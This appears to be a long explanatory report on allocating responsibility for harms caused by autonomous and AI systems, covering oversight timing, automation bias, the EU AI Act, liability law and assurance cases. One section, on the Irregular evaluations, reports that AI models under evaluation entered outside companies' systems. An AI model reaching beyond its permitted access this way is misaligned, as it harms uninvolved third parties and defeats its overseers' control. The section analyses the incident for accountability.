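- Knowledge: a sign of the danger reaches the overseer while that action can still work.
- Authority: the overseer may take the action without breaking a rule or another duty.

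Once the overseer has a suitable action and a recognisable alert, the rest is arithmetic. The inequality from the robot collision needs one more term, q, for the time the operator spends finishing something else before turning to the alert. The operator can carry out the duty only if

q + r + ℓ + b ≤ T

As before, r is the reaction time, ℓ the link delay, b the braking time and T the time from the alert to the harm. If the operator needs a supervisor's permission, the left side also includes the time to get it.

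*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the closest published account, calls oversight effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes staying attentive, which affects the reaction time r, so a company should measure r late in a night shift as well as in a short demonstration. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An operator's intentions help to predict whether oversight will work, but they should not be a condition for having the duty, because an operator could then escape it by not caring. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

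Authority is easier to overlook if nobody checks it separately from causal power, even though one could treat it as part of that power. An engineer can confirm that a stop button works without learning that the company disciplines operators who press it too often.

### One operator and several vans

Suppose a remote operator supervises driverless delivery vans that raise an alert when they are unsure what to do. Using invented numbers, say the operator needs 8 seconds to open the van's video, understand the problem and press stop. The command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and the van takes 3.5 seconds to stop, so if the operator is free, the van stops 12 seconds after the alert. Porter and colleagues consider it unfeasible for a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, so 8 seconds seems plausible for the easier task of stopping one.

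Each alert keeps the operator busy for 30 seconds. The operator handles alerts in order, and each van has at most one open alert. In the worst case with n vans, the other n − 1 vans all raise alerts just before the one that matters. The operator then needs 30(n − 1) + 12 seconds.

| Warning | One van (needs 12 s) | Two vans (42 s) | Four vans (102 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
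| 20 seconds | Possible | Cannot guarantee | Cannot guarantee |
| 60 seconds | Possible | Possible | Cannot guarantee |
| 120 seconds | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Hiring more operators does not help when the warning is 10 seconds, because even an operator with a single van is too slow. With a 20- or 60-second warning, the number of vans per operator determines whether the operator can guarantee a stop.

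A company may object that all four vans rarely raise alerts together. It can use a probability instead, as long as it states the failure rate it accepts. Suppose a warning gives the operator 12 seconds, which is too short to allow any wait, and each van raises four alerts an hour at random times. At 30 seconds per alert, the other three vans keep the operator busy for 3 × 4 × 30 = 360 seconds an hour, so one alert in ten arrives when the operator cannot deal with it in time. With 11 vans, it is one in three. Real alerts also tend to cluster, since heavy rain affects every van at once. When an alert the operator could not reach in time ends in a crash, the tool should identify whoever accepted the failure rate.

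The company could let the operator drop a minor alert for an urgent one, but this does not help when two urgent alerts coincide. A better solution would be for the van to stop itself when it raises an alert and wait until the operator decides it can safely move. That decision has no 12-second deadline unless the van has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

This assumes that the van raises an alert. If the company also expects the operator to notice what the van has missed, that separate duty needs its own check. An operator who looks at four video feeds in turn, for five seconds each, leaves every feed unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. A van at 30 miles an hour covers about 200 metres in 15 seconds, so the operator cannot be sure of seeing a child step into the road.

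An operator can lack the authority to act in time even when the equipment and the warning are adequate. Suppose the operator has two vans and a 60-second warning, but a supervisor must approve any stop on a main road. Approval takes 25 seconds, so the operator now needs 67 seconds, which is longer than the warning. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) discusses this kind of problem as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a role without the authority to fulfil it.

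### Meaningful human control and working as a team

The demand for meaningful human control arose in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

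Suppose the company wants its vans to slow down near schools, but the software accounts only for collisions and delivery times. A van that passes a school at full speed fails the tracking condition, even if an operator is watching it, because it does not respond to the company's reason for slowing down. The condition does not require constant human intervention, since a van that slows down by itself would meet it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this condition to work towards design requirements for cars that a person and an automated system take turns driving.

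The tracing condition requires that someone be responsible, but that person may be an engineer who chose the alert threshold years earlier. A system could therefore meet this condition even if the operator's own duty was impossible to carry out. Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole system, so a company that meets it still has to run the three tests for each person it assigns a duty.

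Under flexible autonomy, a machine sometimes acts entirely on its own and at other times under close human guidance. An overseer may be able to carry out a duty in one mode but not the other, so the tool has to check both modes and the seconds when the system switches between them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that people cannot always tell which part of a system they should take over, or when.

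Co-active design treats people and machines as a team whose activities depend on one another. As Yazdanpanah and colleagues summarise it, team members should be able to observe and direct one another, predict what the others will do, and take over their tasks. Observing and predicting add to the van operator's knowledge, while being able to direct the van and take over from it adds to the operator's power. The approach helps a designer decide what to build when a duty fails the tests. For example, if the operator takes 8 seconds to react, mostly because it is hard to tell what the van is about to do, showing its planned path on the video may reduce the reaction time.

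### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame falls on the operator, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators could have stopped the leak but had no clear sign that there was one. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. In both cases the operators had a formal duty to intervene, but a finding based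 only on that duty would have missed the design of the equipment and the operators' training.

An overseer can still be at fault under this concept. Porter and colleagues discuss the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone was held liable, because earlier failures in the system's development and management also contributed. The driver had a brake, a view of the road and the authority to stop, so she meets most of the oversight condition. It is unclear how long anyone can stay attentive to a car that seldom needs help, and her employer was better placed than she was to find out.

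A responsibility-reasoning tool can itself create a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. This can happen if the tool's model includes the operator's stop button but leaves out the manager who decides how many vans each operator supervises. When an operator can't carry out an oversight duty, the tool should look for another person or group that can. If nobody can, the company has to redesign the system or keep it off the road, because naming an overseer would only determine who gets blamed.

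### Measuring how much the person contributes

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model estimates the human share of responsibility for what a person and a machine do together. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the action that results. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain the action is, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because its output then determines the action, and 1 if the person ignores the machine completely.

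Suppose a system recommends "go" half the time and "stop" half the time. An operator who follows 90% of both kinds of recommendation has a share of 47%. At 99%, the share falls to 8%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies targets for an operator who has the final say. They assume that the operator makes the best use of the machine's advice and weighs errors the same way. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when the machine is three times as good. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can mislead, because the human may have the final say and still contribute very little.

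However, the formula measures the operator's independence from the system, which can be bad. An operator who ignores the system and decides by coin toss gets a share of 100%. The share falls to about 1% for an operator who approves 999 correct recommendations in every thousand and blocks the one that would kill somebody, even though this is what oversight is for. The model also leaves out time, so a 10-second warning and a 60-second one give the same result. A low share is a reason to ask what the overseer is there to do, but it does not show that the overseer is useless.

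*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how closely people follow the model. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, as if inspecting factory goods for defects. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green signal. Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. For half the students, the two groups overlapped so much in length that these students, working alone, were about as accurate as the weaker system. The other half had an easier task and could match the stronger system on their own.

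| Student | System | Best share according to the model | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The model came close except when weaker students had the stronger system. These students overestimated their own ability and relied on the system too little. On the experiment's scale for telling the groups apart, they scored 2.0 with the system, while the system alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better by always following it.

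### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Unlike the students, who trusted a good system too little, other reviewers trust bad suggestions too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, those figures were 82% and 46%.

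These radiologists had the training to do the task and the authority to reject the suggestion. They seem to meet the oversight condition, yet most of the errors still got through. Because an overseer who could notice an error in principle may not do so in practice, the knowledge test needs a measured rate at which people in that job notice errors of that kind, under normal workload and with the system's suggestion in front of them.

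It is unclear why the students and the radiologists erred in opposite directions. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and only a small prize was at stake. The radiologists judged images that take expertise to read, which may have made a confident suggestion harder to dismiss. Whatever the reason, telling all overseers to trust the system less would help some and harm others.

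Giving people a real choice also affects how they see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had a weaker causal link to a drone crash than participants who had a choice. These feelings cannot show who could have prevented the crash, but they do suggest that overseers notice when they have no meaningful choice. A company could ask them about this before an accident.

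### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
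- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover power, knowledge and authority in general terms.

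The Act's oversight requirements do not specify how much warning an overseer needs, how many systems one person may watch, or what proportion of errors the overseer must catch. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. A supplier could give a nurse a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, while the hospital leaves her 20 seconds per patient. A regulator could argue that she is not overseeing the system effectively, but the Act sets no number that would settle the dispute. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is also weak if awareness does little to prevent it.

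With some exceptions, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a watchlist, before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the reviewers' errors are fairly independent. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both miss 4%. The second reviewer adds almost nothing if the same misleading images fool both of them.

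A buyer can fill these gaps with a contract that requires the supplier to state the shortest warning time its system gives. The buyer can then use its own drills to decide how many systems each overseer handles.

### Deriving oversight requirements for generative AI

People who oversee software that drafts text usually have to check its output rather than prevent a collision. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose a way to derive oversight requirements for software built on generative AI. They look for "responsibility gaps", by which they mean mismatches between a person's responsibility and the control that person actually exercises. The term therefore covers more than cases in which no individual is responsible.

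Their example is an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm. It flags risky clauses and proposes changes, a paralegal approves the changes, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. The assistant scores low on both, a pattern that Mao and colleagues call autonomous generation. The analyst can add other factors, here the high sensitivity of contracts.
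2. Describe each person by authority and by type of involvement. The paralegal is a reviewer and the senior lawyer is a coordinator. The other common roles are operator, maintainer and auditor.
3. Pair the system with each role and look up the likely gap in a table of 20 combinations. The paralegal has an accountability gap, because she formally approves changes that she cannot properly check. The senior lawyer has an ownership gap, because several people share responsibility and none clearly accepts it.
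4. Turn each gap into requirements by setting goals, assigning them to people or software, and asking what could prevent them from being met.

In the example, this produces four requirements. The assistant must show sources, a confidence indicator and a short explanation for each change, and must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must verify that evidence supports each change, and the senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

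These requirements do not yet fully meet the oversight condition. If the assistant proposes 60 changes to a contract and the paralegal needs four minutes to check each one, she needs four hours. If the firm allows one hour, she can check only 15 changes. An analyst can add workload to the method as an extra factor, but the basic version does not prompt for it. The requirements also give the senior lawyer logs to audit but do not specify that she may suspend the assistant if the audit goes badly, although a lack of clear authority was part of the gap they were meant to close.

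Mao and colleagues evaluated the method with 24 participants, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant analysed one medical documentation scenario with an ordinary goal-based method and another with the same method plus the new steps. They preferred the new version, with an average of 4.33 out of 5 for overall effectiveness. The new version took about 31 minutes, compared with 29 for the ordinary one.

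Two experts rated the requirements without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings were more mixed. Consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.46 out of 5, and the clarity of the links between gaps and requirements also rose. Completeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.67. The traceability of the reasoning process fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.71, and overall quality rose only from 3.71 to 3.88.

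According to the published procedure, everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also measured the quality of documents, so it is unknown whether a paralegal working under these requirements would catch more bad clauses. The method is therefore best used as a checklist for finding doubtful duties, which the firm then tests.

### When the machine sees more than the person

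The overseer has had the last word so far, but Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to let a machine lead when it can observe more than the person. They point to mature autopilots in aviation. The rectangle experiment supports this, since the weaker students' interventions made a good system worse. The case for letting the machine lead is even simpler when time is short. If a van has less than 12 seconds to avoid a collision, the remote operator cannot help, so automatic braking takes no useful power away from anyone.

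A machine that detects things better than its operator may still weigh the consequences of errors wrongly. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, an operator whose machine is three times as perceptive should have a share of less than 10% if both weigh errors alike. If their thresholds for acting differ more than tenfold, the operator's best share rises to between 40% and 50%. Another of their experiments used a system that caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. The model recommends a share of 73% for a weaker student using that system. A van that brakes hard on a motorway for every plastic bag has the same fault, because it detects objects well but gives too little weight to the lorry behind.

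The person may also know something that the machine's sensors cannot detect. If the police phone the operator to say that a bridge ahead has collapsed, the van should not ignore a command to stop just because it has an excellent view of the road surface. Even a machine that has better information than the operator on average can lack a crucial fact in a particular case, and it may not be able to detect when this happens.

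This favours deciding separately for each hazard whether the van or its operator makes the final decision. The van could refuse a command to move while it detects someone directly in front, but obey every command to stop, except in listed places such as level crossings. For each rule, the company should have evidence that the van does better than its operators and should state whose priorities the rule follows.

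If the van can override the operator's commands, the operator lacks the power to prevent harm by giving one, and responsibility passes to the people who designed and approved the override. The operator keeps part of the duty only if they can switch the override off and the warning leaves enough time to notice that the command was blocked, switch off the override and send the command again.

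## Fitting the tool to liability law, regulation and assurance

The pedestrian who broke her wrist on the stationary delivery robot wants someone to pay for her treatment and lost wages. She could claim that the robot was a defective product, that the company running it was careless, or that the company must pay for its operator's carelessness. None of these claims matches one of the four forms of responsibility, so finding someone blameworthy or sanctionable does not establish that anyone is liable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues partly acknowledged this in 2021 when they listed modelling intention as an open problem for using sanctionability in law. But her three claims do not require intention, so modelling it would not make the forms fit them.

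### Negligence and what a party should have known

Blameworthiness depends on what an agent knew, while negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have known and done. Suppose the company never checked whether its robots blocked pavements after dark, and so did not know that they did. It would not be blameworthy under a test of what it foresaw, but a court could still find it negligent for failing to check.

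A modeller can reduce this mismatch by including enquiries among the available actions. If "review last month's alerts" is one of them, the tool can show that the company could have discovered the problem and then prevented the fall, but not that it ought to have done the review. That duty depends on the cost, the risk and what other firms do. Someone has to supply it as a norm, and in a disputed case a judge decides the norm.

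The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms is the most recent general account of how English law would treat such a claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published the non-binding statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). According to the summary in Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*, contracts will settle most disputes within an AI supply chain, and negligence will govern most cases where there is no contract. The pedestrian has no contract with the company, so hers is a negligence case.

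She also has to prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken care (the "but for" test). The taskforce thinks courts can generally apply this test to AI. It is easier to meet than the strategic test, which requires that the defendant could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. Suppose the operator could have phoned a nearby shop, and there was a 70% chance that someone would have come out and moved the robot. The tool would not find the operator individually responsible, because the call might not have worked. But a civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so a 70% chance is enough to prove causation. A finding that someone could not have guaranteed that the harm was avoided is therefore no defence to negligence.

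The but-for test also gives a different answer from the Shapley value at the icy junction, where neither vehicle braked and the shares were 0.64 for A1 and 0.24 for A2. Braking would have stopped A1 with probability 0.8 and A2 with probability 0.4. If failing to brake was careless in both cases, a court would probably hold that A1's failure caused the crash and A2's did not, because A2 would more likely than not have slid anyway. It would not order A2's owner to pay 24%, because in English personal injury law a claimant who cannot prove causation on the balance of probabilities usually gets nothing.

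Courts sometimes relax the but-for test of causation. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer recover damages from employers who had each materially increased the risk, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. A finding about how much each party raised the probability of harm would be good evidence in such a case, but the exception is narrow.

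Degrees of responsibility are more useful once a court has found two parties liable. The claimant can usually recover the full amount from either of them. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court can then divide that amount between them as is just and equitable, considering how far each was responsible for the damage. A Shapley share could support an argument about that division, though judges also consider how badly each party behaved.

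### Vicarious liability and roles

An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits in close connection with the job, even if the employer was not at fault and could not have prevented it. A tool could help prove that the operator had accepted the duty to move the robot, saw the alert and had a working link. It could not prove that failing to act was careless, or that the operator's relationship with the company was close enough to employment.

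The taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because the system is not a legal person. A tool that represents machines as agents may record the robot accepting a delivery from the dispatcher in the same form as it would record a human courier accepting one, but of the two, only the courier's carelessness could make the company vicariously liable. If the operator did everything right and the robot drove badly, the pedestrian has to show either that the robot was defective or that the company itself was careless, perhaps by giving one operator 20 robots.

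Contractors cause a similar difficulty. In the accountability protocol that records commitments, an agent that passes a job to another stays accountable for it. In English law, a company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but some duties are non-delegable, so the company answers for them whoever does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the taskforce's statement says more about these duties than the draft did. A lawyer has to mark which duties in the model are non-delegable in law, since all of them are non-delegable in the record of commitments.

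### Product liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes a manufacturer liable for injury or damage caused by a defective product, and now counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The pedestrian has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not what the manufacturer knew.

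Knowledge is relevant only to a defence, which member states can exclude in some circumstances. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A tool that tests which situations the manufacturer itself could tell apart would not establish this defence, because the defence fails if anyone else could have discovered the defect.

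The Directive can also make a party liable even if it had no power to prevent the harm. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too, even if it never had access to the software. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify a liable company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. A strategic tool would classify neither of them as responsible for the accident.

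A responsibility gap differs from what lawyers call a liability gap. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned of "liability gaps" in which no person is liable for what an AI system does. If nobody could have prevented an injury but an importer has to pay for it, there is a responsibility gap but no liability gap.

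The manufacturer's control is the Directive's closest concept to strategic ability, and it lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a software defect arose after the sale or that a missing safety update caused the defect. A tool could prove that the manufacturer was able to send an update that would have stopped the robot from getting lost. This would not prove that the robot was defective, since the existence of a better version does not by itself make a product defective.

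The claimant's main problem is often getting evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The Directive also creates several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

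| What the court presumes | When | What a finding could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A preliminary finding may help make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that protects against this kind of harm | Proof that the logged behaviour broke the requirement |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Little, since the malfunction is obvious |
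| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A defendant could use it to show that the harm would have happened anyway |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | A probability, if the framework can express one |

The first presumption would have mattered in a case like Benavides v. Tesla, where the plaintiffs spent years asking for a data file. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that failed to hand over such a file would have to prove that its product was not defective.

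The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. A tool therefore needs the date the robot went on sale as well as the date of the accident.

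Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Spain was at an early stage in October, and Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. These could include the vendor of a responsibility-reasoning tool if the manufacturer had used the tool to analyse the accident. The vendor could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court would not presume a defect if a third party failed to disclose. A manufacturer could therefore more easily keep an unfavourable analysis out of court if the vendor held the only copy.

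The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where strict liability currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. This includes the delivery robot but not a triage program that a hospital downloads. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed extending the regime to software and AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the closing date for responses and late 2027 for the final report.

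Under one proposal described in Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), a defendant in a case of exceptional evidential difficulty would have to either try to rebut a presumption of defect or accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%. That 50% would be a discount for uncertainty about the defect, but readers of a tool's output could take it to mean that the manufacturer was half responsible for the injury.

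### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it that October.

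Someone injured by a robot in the EU may therefore find it easier to get evidence from its manufacturer than from the company that runs it. A claim that the company running the robot was careless depends on national rules about disclosure and proof. The difference disappears if that company builds robots for its own use, because the Product Liability Directive then counts it as a manufacturer.

The AI Act's requirements can affect a compensation claim, although the Act itself does not give injured people a right to compensation. A court can presume a defect when a mandatory safety requirement is breached, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably count as mandatory safety requirements. In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including the duties on logging and human oversight.

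| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Suppose a supplier starts selling a triage program in January 2027 and it harms a patient in March. If the member state has put the new Product Liability Directive into law, the patient can ask for disclosure. But the patient cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements, because those requirements do not yet bind the supplier. A tool that stores norms without their start dates would get this case wrong.

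### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties to particular roles before a vehicle drives itself on the road. A tool can check whether the holder of each role was able to carry out that role's duties.

| Role | Main duty | What a tool could check |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, such as the manufacturer or software developer | Ensure that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally | Whether the vehicle could have obeyed the traffic rules, and whether the entity could have corrected the fault |
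| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | Oversee the journey and deal with problems | Whether its staff had the time, information and working links to respond |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive it | Take over when the vehicle properly demands it | Whether the demand reached the user and left enough time |

The law can separate liability from ability, as it does for the user-in-charge. While an authorised feature is driving, that person generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. A tool might correctly find that the user could have seen a cyclist and braked, but under the Act this ability does not make the user guilty of a driving offence. The immunity ends if the user fails to take over before the transition period runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to take control, so the arithmetic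 for checking an oversight duty applies here too. A driver using a driver-assistance feature such as Tesla's Autopilot would not have this immunity, because that person is still driving.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever is liable. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. An inspector could use a finding about who can prevent a repeat, while the insurer would want a finding about who should reimburse it. If the two share a tool, the inspector's report should leave out degrees of responsibility.

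The scheme depends on secondary legislation. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

### York's responsibility assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets some goal. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers have long used safety cases of this kind for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes a project to develop a responsibility assurance case, an argument that the tracing and allocation of responsibility are sufficient and complete.

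Tracing means following a system's decision or its outcome back to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users, as far as possible. Allocating means assigning roles across the system's life and working out in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible for different outcomes. For the delivery robots, the main claim might be that the company has allocated responsibility for every blocked pavement and can trace each blockage afterwards. It could rest on these smaller claims:

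1. Each duty has a holder who has accepted it. The evidence is the record of commitments, along with interviews in which staff separately name the same person.
2. Each holder is able to carry out the duty. The evidence is a model-checking result and reaction times from drills.
3. The logs are enough to trace a blockage. The evidence is a deletion test on the log's fields.
4. The company knows who would be liable in foreseeable cases. The evidence is contracts, insurance policies and legal advice.
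5. The list of duties and parties is complete. The evidence is past accidents, complaints and a review by outsiders.

Formal results belong mainly under the second and third claims. A model checker might prove that, in every state where a robot blocks the pavement, at least one person on duty can move it within two minutes. That proof needs its own supporting claims, such as that operators react as fast as modelled and that the model includes a failed radio link. If operators react more slowly in a night-shift drill, a reviewer can see which claim is no longer supported and which conclusions depend on it.

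The fifth claim is the hardest to support, because a proof will succeed even if the engineer left out the map supplier whose error sent the robot the wrong way. The fourth claim can only be conditional, because the taskforce expects liability for AI harms to depend heavily on the facts of each case. A reasonable entry would be "If the operator saw the alert and ignored it, the company is probably liable", rather than the unconditional "the company is liable for blocked pavements".

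An assurance case also needs a reader independent of the company. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. They wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards directly into formal specifications for a tool to check. An engineer still has to translate them, so the assurance case should argue that the formal rule means the same as the written one.

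### The Irregular evaluations

In 2026, AI models entered the systems of outside companies during evaluations by the contractor Irregular. Those companies had no role in the tests. An inquiry has to look at the models' developers, the contractor and the people who worked for them.

The finding depends mainly on who configured the test environment and who had to check it. If Irregular alone controlled what a model could reach, it could have prevented the intrusion by blocking outside access. If the developer could also have restricted access, either firm could have prevented it. If each firm assumed that the other had checked the configuration, the duty to check was duplicated, which a responsibility model should expose before a test begins. The contract between them would show who was accountable to whom, but it would not limit what the affected companies could claim.

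For a question about configuration, the history should start when someone first set up the environment. If it started earlier, the tool would always list the developer, because the developer could have declined to supply the model.

When a firm says publicly that it accepts responsibility, it may mean that the task was its own, that it will pay for the damage, or only that it will fix the problem. The statement does not prove that the firm could have prevented the intrusion on its own, and it does not clear anyone else. A tool should store it as a dated statement by a named party and leave the degrees of responsibility unchanged.

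The revised Product Liability Directive would not help the affected companies, because only natural persons can claim under it. Under English law, they would probably have to rely on negligence. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports the taskforce's view that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger", which might include a capable model in a poorly isolated test. An employer could also be vicariously liable if an engineer's careless configuration caused the harm.

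In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm to others. If negligence is the only basis, a careful firm pays nothing and the outsiders bear the loss. A responsibility-reasoning tool could test one premise by checking whether full isolation was possible and would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the firms could have eliminated the risk, and the dispute is about whether reasonable care required them to.

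### Whether to automate attribution

In 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed decision support rather than automated judging, because they expected more failures than courts could judge by hand. Yet in the same passage they called for techniques to decide who is sanctionable for a crash "in an automated manner". With decision support, a judge reads the tool's finding along with other evidence, whereas most people would receive only the finding if the decision were automated.

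Many injured people can get compensation without anyone attributing responsibility for the accident, which weakens the argument from volume. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974. In Great Britain, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle must pay the injured person before anyone settles who was to blame. The remaining disputes are largely between insurers and manufacturers, who handle many similar claims and can afford experts. Automated attribution could save them a lot of work, and they can agree on the rules in advance. The case for imposing it on an injured pedestrian or an operator facing dismissal is much weaker.

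The main objection to automation is that it moves a public judgement into a vendor's model. Somebody has to choose the outcome, the starting point of the history, the ranking of norms and the meaning of reasonable care. Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply that the method should follow the normative theory that the legal authorities use. This works for a speed limit but not for reasonable care, because courts develop that standard case by case. The taskforce's confidence in English law rests on judges extending old decisions to new situations by analogy, which they cannot do if the new cases never reach them. The EU will publish appeal judgments under the new Directive in a public database, but the database will not include private settlements based on a vendor's finding.

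A shared model's mistakes follow a different pattern from those of judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool handles 50,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If the cause is that the model's reaction time is set too short, most of the 1,000 errors will go against operators. A thousand errors by different judges would probably be more mixed. However, someone who finds the faulty assumption can correct it and rerun every affected case, which no court could do with its old judgments. This is possible only if the vendor keeps the models and logs and outsiders can inspect them.

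For now, the courts of England and Wales have ruled out the stronger proposal for their own decisions. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the judiciary holds that AI may support court work but not replace judicial decision-making. Insurers or employers could still rely on a finding before a case gets to court, and most of the 50,000 claims would end at that stage.

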